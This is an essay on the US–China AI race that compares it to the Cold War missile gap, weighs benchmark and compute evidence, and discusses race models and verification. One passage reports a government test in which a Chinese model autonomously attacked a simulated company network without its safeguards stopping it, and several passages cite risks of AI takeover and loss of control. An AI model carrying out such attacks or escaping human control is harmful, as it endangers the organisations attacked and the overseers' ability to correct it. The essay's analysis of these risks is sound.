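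The same disagreement arose after the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

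A week after the release, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3's hacking skills with those of the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models gained it on about 20. These were preliminary tests of one skill, but hacking is much closer to military power than website design is.

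Some comparisons use percentages instead of months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), found that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in March and that the gap had "effectively closed". In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record. A small percentage can still represent a long time. If the best American score on some scale rose by 4 per cent a year, a lead of 2.7 per cent would equal about eight months of progress.

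Estimates of how many months China's AI lags behind also vary. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives one of the lowest. A Mozilla study gives a middle estimate, which Tom's Hardware reported in September in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI has the longest record.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 months |
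| Asia Society | Best Chinese and American models | 2 to 3 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models, September 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models from any country, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |

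Timing explains some of the spread. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each one matches an American model that is six months old. The company is six months behind on release day and twelve months behind just before its next release, so its average lag is nine months. Journalists tend to write about the gap in the week of a release, when it is smallest. Because many Chinese companies release models at different times, the swings in the overall gap are smaller, but they do not disappear.

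The gap may now be widening. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report from late November, quotes people familiar with the plans of two leading developers. Z.AI had meant to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month, but it might not appear until 2027, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. In the example above, that would raise the average lag from nine months to twelve. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag may be nine months.

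So China is behind by a few months to most of a year, depending on the skill. That gap is much smaller than it would be if China could not compete. But it is hard to find a broad, careful test in which China leads.

### Chips, electricity and money

China is weakest in computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia, its American counterpart. Huawei makes fewer chips and each is less powerful, so the two disadvantages multiply. For example, a company that made a fifth as many chips, each a fifth as powerful, would produce 25 times less computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because American export controls restrict the equipment it needs.

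This differs from the ratio between the two countries' computing power, because Nvidia sells to the whole world, including China. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia had 34 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, against Huawei's 28 per cent. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of such computing.

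Electricity is China's great strength. City Journal reports that the country added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in one recent year. The article also cites a US government estimate that China could make only 200,000 of what was then Huawei's best AI chip, so a Chinese developer is much more likely to run short of chips than of power.

Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports planned Chinese investment of $532 billion over five years, and a plan by DeepSeek to put 160,000 newer Huawei chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. If the investment figure is right, it comes to about $106 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend roughly six times that in 2026. The Chinese total may leave out some private spending, and Chinese developers get a lot for their money. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than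 a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Even so, these figures do not show China outspending the United States.

### What the Chinese government wants

American fears of an AI race began with a 2017 Chinese plan that aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Lovely points out that the plan defined success partly as an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion. One market-research firm was already projecting that China's AI industry would reach $155 billion by 2030. A government that expected to build superintelligence would presumably have set a higher target.

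More recent plans also concentrate on spreading AI through the economy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on a study by the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative focuses on using AI in industry, raising growth and coping with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but it does not commit the country to a method. Translation can add to the alarm. The usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who wants software that is useful in many industries can sound in English as if they want AI that surpasses humans.

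Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing on other measures of progress, which Chan lists as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. According to a comment by Gwern in Lovely's article, the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West, talked to officials, investors and researchers in China in 2024. Hsu reported that they had no interest in an arms race and a "quiet confidence" that China could copy whatever mattered a few years later.

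Company leaders are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But their companies have far fewer resources than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Transformer's article appeared, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

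None of this rules out a secret programme, since no public plan mentioned the Manhattan Project either. A better reason to doubt that one exists is that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer calls a necessary condition for a serious state effort. If chips are as scarce as the export figures suggest, Beijing would have to take them from companies that are already short of them. This might be hard to spot at first, because American restrictions also cause shortages. But a diversion large enough to matter should eventually show up as delayed models, idle companies and new data centres with no customers.

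### The errors of 1957 to 1961, one by one

American analysts of the missile gap took what the Soviet Union could build as a guide to what it would build. Helberg's claim that China is racing to AGI depends on a similar inference, from China's stated wish to lead in AI and its companies' ability to build strong models. The inference is much older than the commission's report. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. Nine years later, there is still no public evidence of the project. Transformer, which takes the story from the New Yorker, adds that one of the officials later decided the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

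A commission that recommends a race should present its evidence, and this one's failure to do so is a good reason to reject the recommendation. It is weaker evidence that China is not racing, so Lovely's inference needs some care. The report contained basic mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", so the commission may have missed evidence that better-informed people would have found. Lovely accepts this and does not claim that China is definitely not racing.

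The missile analysts also refused to treat failed searches as evidence against a large Soviet force. The nearest equivalent is the assumption that China's best work must be hidden. The USCC made this assumption about quantum computers in 2025, and Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, has said that China's best work is hidden. This could well be true, since most leading developers have unreleased models and armies seldom publish what they can do. The Cipher Brief quotes Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec making a similar point about the public figures for the AI gap, and he allows that the true gap could be either smaller or larger than the published one.

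Kuiken's remark becomes an error only if no evidence could count against it. An American official who says that China has a secret model equal to the best American ones should be asked which chips trained it, where they are, and why Z.AI and Moonshot are struggling for computing power if the state has plenty. If the official replies that the lack of answers shows how well China hides things, that is the same reasoning the Air Force used in June 1961, when it was sure that new missile sites would replace any that turned out to be mistakes. American companies have hidden models too. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses with systems that nobody outside had tested, so secrecy could also make the public figures overstate how well China compares.

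Another mistake was to assume a smooth build-up. AI progress depends on chips, access and luck, as the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot show. Asia Society's figures show the gap falling from 12–14 months to two or three, and an observer in the summer of 2026 could have repeated the mistake by extending that trend to predict when China would take the lead. Huawei's published plans for future chips and the government's target for 2030 need the same caution, because a plan does not show how hard it will be to carry out. Optimists in Washington can make the same mistake by expecting export controls to keep China eight months behind for ever.

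The last weakness was that analysts supplied numbers because planners needed them. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI sells to the Pentagon and had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Wang's claim is hard to check because China does not publish its military AI budget, and the ratio means little without a definition of AI spending. If he meant all spending on AI, the American total was far too large for the claim to be plausible. If he meant military budgets, the sum was small. The Pentagon asked for about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, and three times that is $5.4 billion, less than 1 per cent of what four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

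Figures for the lag in months are more transparent, because their sources usually explain what they measured, but people who repeat the figures soon leave out the explanation. "China is two months behind" and "China is eight months behind" were both defensible statements about the same model in the same month.

The mistake about intentions has therefore recurred most clearly and is the least excusable. The mistake of treating silence as concealment has recurred in some cases. The other two mistakes have recurred in a milder form, because other people can usually check the numbers.

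### Where the comparison breaks down

During the missile gap, American politicians said that the Soviet Union was ahead or soon would be. Most people who now worry about China accept that the United States leads but say that its lead is thin. The tests suggest they are roughly right. The claim most like the old one came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, who said in November 2024 that the United States faced a "compute gap". But the figures for Huawei and Nvidia show that the United States is far ahead in computing power.

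American analysts can also test much of what they are arguing about. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself on chips in cloud data centres, whereas the CIA had no Soviet ICBM to take apart in 1960. A false belief about China's public models should not last four years, since anyone with enough chips can check it within weeks. But the open models reveal nothing about military systems or Xi Jinping's intentions, which are hidden from analysts much as Soviet production plans were hidden from satellites.

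The missile gap was an overestimate of a rival, but forecasters have also underestimated China's models. They expected American export controls to hold Chinese developers back, and then DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American system. Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a similar shock. Someone who had learned only to distrust alarming claims about a rival would have been wrong both times. Sputnik was a real achievement too, but analysts in 1957 drew the wrong conclusions from it. R1 and Kimi K3 are good evidence that talented Chinese engineers can do a lot with limited means, but not that the Chinese government has ordered a sprint.

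A lag in months is also a poor measure of military strength. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months is almost meaningless for an army, which needs years to turn a new technology into a battlefield advantage. That weakens the case for panic about a small lead, but it also means a country could be behind on every benchmark and still be ahead in putting AI into drones.

### Who promotes the race

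Technology companies have used fear of China to argue for a wide range of policies. Transformer traces the practice to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran similar advertisements in 2025. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times, and cited it as a reason to build data centres faster and to let companies train models on copyrighted work.

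Some people who make this argument have a financial stake in it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, and soon started a fund to invest in energy and chips. The fund has more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. Palantir, whose chief executive presents AI as a contest that either America or its adversaries will win, has won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion.

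Yet the companies disagree about what to do. Anthropic wants strict controls on chip exports, while Nvidia calls such controls misguided and says America wins by selling its technology everywhere. Each tells Washington that its own policy will beat China, so the race story cannot simply be a device for promoting one policy. An interested party can also be right, as the Army and Navy were with their low missile estimates. Altman's sales pitch deserved to fail because he had no evidence for it, whatever OpenAI hoped to gain. Transformer, whose article criticises the Biden administration's policy of holding China back, has interests to declare as well. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two research organisations that helped to shape that policy.

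Ó hÉigeartaigh goes beyond exposing the lobbyists and argues that the race to a decisive strategic advantage is largely an American construction, a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The term "race" has two meanings in this dispute. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both countries as racing to develop more powerful models, and in that everyday sense they plainly are, since companies in each want to outdo the other's. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is about a government sprint to superintelligence. The published plans and the scattered computing power support him, though some of the best evidence dates from spring 2026, before Kimi K3 and the new American chip rule.

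### Replies from people who think the threat is real

Washington Post columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) responds to the missile-gap comparison in *The AI danger that matters most?* He argues that the United States could have closed a real missile gap by building more missiles, but that an AI gap might not be closable. Better AI helps to build better AI, so the country in front would improve faster, and the country behind could never catch up. On this view, it is worth overestimating China because underestimating it could leave the United States permanently behind.

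If a lead grows by itself, though, the American lead should be growing now, and China should already be unable to catch up. Thiessen's mechanism would then be a reason for Americans to feel safer. The record since 2023 shows no steady growth. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag have ranged from 4 to 14 months, and newer ones are mostly near the lower end. Self-improvement may become stronger, and a small lead might then suddenly matter a great deal, but Katzke and Futerman think losing control is most likely in that case.

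Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants the industry to slow down, also believes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's case "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would defeat a country with more factories, engineers and minerals. Amodei's supporters could answer that nobody can specify this in advance for a technology that does not yet exist. But that ignorance also makes it impossible to say how much risk a country should accept to stay ahead.

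At the Freeman Spogli Institute, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra made a more modest reply that does not depend on a race. He argued that absolute capability matters even if the lead stays at six to nine months, since a model well behind the frontier may still be good enough to do serious harm. The tests of Kimi K3 support this. In one of ten attempts it took over the whole simulated network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies without human help once it had a way in, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. Measuring the gap accurately would not have removed that danger. Chhabra's point is a reason to improve defences and talk with Beijing about safeguards, but not a reason to reach superintelligence first.

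Distillation complicates the claim that China would win if America slowed down. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Chhabra himself said that distillation keeps a developer behind the frontier. If Chinese companies depend heavily on American models' output, a slower American frontier would leave them with less to learn from. They would close some of the gap during a pause, but to pass the American models they would have to do more of the work alone, with fewer chips. Nobody knows how heavily they depend on that output, so this supports Vagle's conclusion without proving it.

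The belief in a race may also change China's behaviour. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant pointed to the first line of America's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers feared that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear forces. If China's leaders come to share that fear, they will have their own reason to race, and the claim Helberg made without evidence in 2024 could become true.

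## What to do when a rival's effort is uncertain

The American government may have to decide how to respond to a possible Chinese sprint before it knows whether one exists. People cite the fears of a German bomb and a missile gap because both were false alarms, so these cases cannot show how often such fears are justified.

### Errors in both directions

American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet bombers before they overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. In the mid-1950s they expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers within a few years, and one Air Force forecast was 500. In October 1963 the CIA estimated that the Soviet heavy bomber fleet had 180 to 205 aircraft, including tankers.

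They made the opposite mistake about the first Soviet atomic test, which came almost four years before the date they had thought most likely.

American intelligence agencies also underestimated the Soviet missile force of the late 1960s. In an October 1963 estimate, they forecast 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969, but the Soviet Union had about 1,000 by then and was close to overtaking the United States. The agencies had seen no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, and they judged it "unlikely to undertake large-scale programs on a crash basis". They expected missile defence, the space programme and the civilian economy to compete with ICBMs for money and skilled workers.

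This was reasonable in 1963, because the Soviet Union had interrupted its missile deployment the year before and the agencies had just lowered their forecast for the next two years. But Khrushchev lost power in 1964, and his successors built missiles much faster. A forecast that is right about a rival's current policy can still fail if the policy changes.

Shorter-term forecasts are safer because analysts can base them on what a rival is already building. In September 1961 the CIA correctly forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963. It reached the top of that range by assuming that about 25 launchers were already in service, that eight complexes of eight launchers each were under construction, and that work on four more complexes would begin by the end of the year, for a total of 121 launchers.

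The Soviet Union overestimated the American biological weapons programme. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up its programme, and the country destroyed its stocks. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. Soviet officials secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because they believed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat. Western governments underestimated the size of the Soviet programme until a scientist who had worked in it defected to Britain in 1989.

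| What analysts or officials believed | What was true | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Germany might build a bomb first (1939–44) | Germany had only a small research project | Too high |
| First Soviet atomic test most likely in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Too low |
| 500 Soviet long-range bombers | About 200 in 1963, including tankers | Too high |
| 140–200 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | About four | Too high |
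| 400–700 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1969 | About 1,000 | Too low |
| The United States was still making biological weapons (1970s) | It had stopped | Too high |
| The Soviet Union had at most a modest biological weapons programme (1970s and 1980s) | It had the largest in history | Too low |

Four of the seven errors are overestimates and three are underestimates, which is no basis for a general rule. Analysts may also overcorrect for their last mistake. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western agencies had realised. In 2003 the same agencies were confident that Iraq was hiding forbidden weapons, but it had largely abandoned its programmes. The cautious forecast of 1963 came soon after the embarrassment of the missile gap, although the timing does not prove that one led to the other.

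### Why famous cases are a biased sample

People remember false alarms that led to expensive responses. When officials correctly fear a rival's weapon, historians treat the response as ordinary defence policy, and hardly anyone writes about false alarms that officials ignored.

Suppose officials raised 100 alarms about rivals and 70 were correct. Suppose also that historians wrote books about ten of the 30 false alarms, because they make good stories, and about two of the correct ones. Someone who read all twelve books would conclude that 83 per cent of alarms are false, when the real figure is 30 per cent.

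Responding to an alarm can also make it hard to tell later whether the alarm was correct. A rival might begin a sprint, see that it cannot win against a large American effort, and quietly stop. Historians would later find no serious rival project and call the alarm false. This did not happen with Germany, which passed up a bomb project for reasons unrelated to the American effort, but it could happen elsewhere.

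A fairer method is to collect every forecast an agency made over a fixed period and compare them with later counts. Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist who had warned about vulnerable bombers, did this in 1974 with official American forecasts of Soviet forces and found that most had been too low. However, his sample began in the early 1960s, just after the worst overestimates of the missile gap, so his choice of years favoured his conclusion.

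The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Belfield and Ruhl warns of biases that make people see threats where none exist. Those biases are real, but the historical record also contains threats that people failed to see, so it supports checking alarming and reassuring claims with equal care. The probability that China is sprinting today has to come from evidence about China rather than from that record.

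### The value of finding out

A simple calculation shows why that evidence is worth having. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is sprinting. Suppose a sprint is worth +40 to the United States if the rival is also sprinting and −10 if the rival is not, because of wasted money and added danger. Holding back counts as 0 in both cases. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones.

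The average value of a sprint is 40*p* − 10(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.3 this is 12 − 7 = 5. A government that had to decide at once should therefore sprint, even though its rival is probably idle. Frisch and Peierls used similar reasoning in 1940.

A government that could first learn whether its rival was sprinting would sprint only in the 30 per cent of cases where it was, for an average result of 0.3 × 40 = 12. The information is therefore worth 12 − 5 = 7, more than the sprint itself.

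Rendall and colleagues fear that an American sprint might provoke an idle rival into starting one. If that risk lowers the score for sprinting against an idle rival from −10 to −20, a sprint at *p* = 0.3 is worth 12 − 14 = −2, and the government should hold back unless it learns more. Sprinting is now the better choice only when *p* is above 33 per cent, up from 20 per cent with the original scores. Information also becomes more valuable, because a government that knew the truth would still average 12, while one that didn't would now get 0 by holding back.

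Real intelligence is never perfect, so suppose an investigation gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the rival is sprinting. With the original scores, a government that sprinted only when the investigation found a rival sprint would average 8.2. The investigation would then be worth 3.2 points, compared with 7 for a perfect one. Those 3.2 points could still matter a great deal if each stood for billions of dollars or a small change in the risk of war.

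Investigating also takes time, and if the rival is sprinting, a sprint that starts a year late is worth less than one that starts now. In the first example, waiting for a certain answer is better than sprinting immediately if the late sprint is worth more than about 17 of the original 40. This condition is easy to meet if AGI is ten years away, but it might fail if a lead of a few months could decide the outcome.

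Evidence about a rival's effort is useful only if it could change the decision whether to sprint. Some people think a sprint would probably end with humans losing control of AI, and they would oppose one even if a rival were sprinting. Others want the United States to build superintelligence quickly for its medical and economic benefits, whatever China does. Better evidence about China cannot settle their disagreement. It matters most to people who would support a sprint only in response to a Chinese one, which is how American politicians usually justify sprinting.

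### When more information increases the danger

The calculation treats the rival's effort as fixed but unknown, but in a real race both sides watch each other and adjust. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this. In the model, teams that know more about one another's capabilities, and about their own, can end up taking more risks.

Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Each team also has a level of enmity, which is how much it minds another team winning.

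Take two teams that each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Their capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. The average chance of disaster depends on what they know:

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's capability gains too little from cutting precautions to make the risk worthwhile. When both capabilities are public, the trailing team has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions. The leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows. A lead of 0.9 lets it choose a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance. Small leads are more common than large ones in this example, so publishing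 the capabilities makes the average outcome worse.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied when information has this effect, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a lead improves a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They found that teams have more room to be careful when they learn that the gap in their capabilities is large, and more reason to cut corners when they learn that the race is close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins.

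These results are compatible with Belfield's advice to find out whether a rival is racing at all, because the models assume that every team is already racing and that none can drop out. If American officials learned in time that China was not sprinting, they would lose their main reason to start a sprint themselves, and the kind of race the models describe might never happen.

Some of the conflict remains, because investigators cannot choose what they will find. If an American agency discovered a secret Chinese project only six weeks behind the leading American one, both race models suggest that the news could make American developers less careful. It would still be better to know about the project if the government would use the knowledge to negotiate or to protect its AI systems from theft, but neither race model includes these responses. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path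 to Artificial General Intelligence*, builds a series of race models for RAND and finds that adding shared dangers to them, such as misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

Governments can also be selective about what they reveal. News that China has no crash programme would be calming, but news that its best model is only three months behind America's might not be. Companies and testers publish comparisons of American and Chinese models every few weeks, so developers already have much of the information that is dangerous in models of AI races. But nobody publishes reliable evidence about whether Beijing has ordered a sprint, so governments lack the information that Belfield thinks could prevent a race.

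### Signs of a crash effort

A crash programme for AI would need chips, electricity, skilled people and money. Each leaves traces, but none of the traces is conclusive:

| Sign | What would suggest a sprint | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Orders much larger than companies need to serve their customers | Smuggled chips, and existing chips moved from other work |
| Power use | A site that uses as much electricity as a city but has no obvious customers | A project spread over many ordinary data centres |
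| Publications | Several leading researchers stop publishing at about the same time | Little-known researchers, and people whose employers never let them publish |
| Budgets | A sudden large payment to a laboratory or ministry | Secret military funds, and orders that make private companies pay |

Advanced chips are the most promising thing to count because only a few factories make them. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Inspectors would trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the plan, estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them. Rodriguez and Cox, in their account of the plan, say that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners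 could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

Those figures assume that both governments cooperate. Even then, if the world had 20 million advanced chips, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 300,000, almost twice as many as DeepSeek plans to install at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Without an agreement, American agencies would have no inspectors in China and no access to Huawei's sales records. IFP, a Washington think tank, therefore recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without another country's help.

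Finding the chips would still not reveal how they are being used. An inspector would have to check that the known data centres are being used as their owners declare and that no others exist. Satellites can help inspectors look for other sites, but without access to the machines or their records, inspectors can do little to check how the known ones are used.

Belfield suggested watching for researchers who "go dark". This is weaker evidence than it was in 1942, when Flerov noticed that American physicists had fallen silent. Suppose leading Chinese researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping publication if there were a sprint, and a 40 per cent chance of stopping without one, to protect their companies' trade secrets. An analyst who began with *p* = 0.3 and saw them stop should raise it to about 0.46. If they kept publishing, *p* should fall to about 0.13. That is below the 20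 per cent threshold in the first example, so continued publication could be enough to change the decision. The missile-gap analysts made too little use of the absence of expected signs.

Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but only if they don't all have the same innocent cause. A company that expects a profitable new product might buy chips, build a data centre, raise money and forbid its staff to publish. It would show every sign in the table without any order from the government. American companies have done all of this in 2026, so a Chinese analyst using the same list could easily conclude that Washington had already started a crash programme.

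A government could also fake some of the signs. The Bulletin article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake and that rivals may then spend heavily trying to match abilities nobody has. Khrushchev gained influence by claiming missiles he did not have. Analysts should give more weight to signs that are expensive to produce, because a false announcement or staged demonstration is cheap, while buying 100,000 chips for show is very expensive.

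A more dangerous response also requires stronger evidence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by an author at RAND, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Weaker evidence is enough to justify better protection for American models, which would be worth having even if the suspicion about the rival proved wrong.

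### Anthropic's delay

A company has to make similar decisions with even less information. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

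Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 23 per cent of a 6-month lead and about 12 per cent of a 12-month lead.

Anthropic's delay of one large training run probably has a much smaller effect on AI progress, because its researchers can still run experiments and improve the models they already have. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect.

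Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps to it as AI takes over more of the research, because it would apply again to each new AI model. In the group's forecasting model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates are very uncertain because they depend on how much AI speeds up its own development.

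If the estimate for the training delay is even roughly right, Anthropic did not need to know whether China was making an all-out effort. Three days is less than 2 per cent of a six-month lead, so the delay would matter little even against a determined rival. Better security for the weights would be more valuable against such a rival, which would have a strong reason to steal them. But a few days give society almost no extra time to prepare, so most of the benefit must come from Anthropic's work on security and alignment during the six weeks.

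Outsiders have no good way to confirm the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a false claim. Chinese officials might not find that reassuring. Soviet officials did not believe an American president's public announcement that the country's biological weapons programme was over.

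Companies could make such announcements easier to believe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for every leading developer to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then move chips from research on more capable models to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that this policy, with a 15 per cent cap from January 2027, would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

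### Whether to stop while finding out

Lifland wants the United States to go much further by pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume research, but as slowly as it can without losing. Under this plan, a country holds back until it has good evidence that its rival is racing, and the talks provide some of that evidence.

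Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and believes careful developers can build AI safely. He instead wants slower development, talks with China, and continued controls on chip exports.

Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, the United States cannot gain enough time by giving up its lead, and it needs an agreement with China whether or not China is sprinting now. If a year or two would be enough, a slowdown by American companies could provide much of that time, and how much of their lead they could safely give up would depend on China's intentions.

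Lifland's plan would require American officials to make a difficult judgment from failed talks about whether China was determined to race. The Soviet Union was working urgently on a bomb when it rejected the Baruch Plan, but a country with no such project might have rejected the same terms. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would be similarly ambiguous. It would be stronger evidence that China was determined to race if the United States had first offered to accept the same inspections and to stop at the same time as China.

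### RAND's advice to keep options open

In September 2026, RAND, whose strategists had worried about a Soviet first strike during the missile gap, addressed this kind of uncertainty in "Freedom of Action", a strategy for the United States. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, RAND recommends spending money to keep several policies possible and does not try to identify the best one now, because too much about the path to superintelligence is unknown (Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*).

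RAND describes seven strategies, which range from American dominance to a verified global halt, and include developing superintelligence jointly with China. The choice depends on five uncertainties:

- how soon AI will become too dangerous to be worth the benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can live together stably
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one country can gain a decisive strategic advantage
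- whether controls on technology can stop other countries' AI programmes

These questions are more basic than whether China is sprinting, because their answers determine how much a Chinese sprint would matter.

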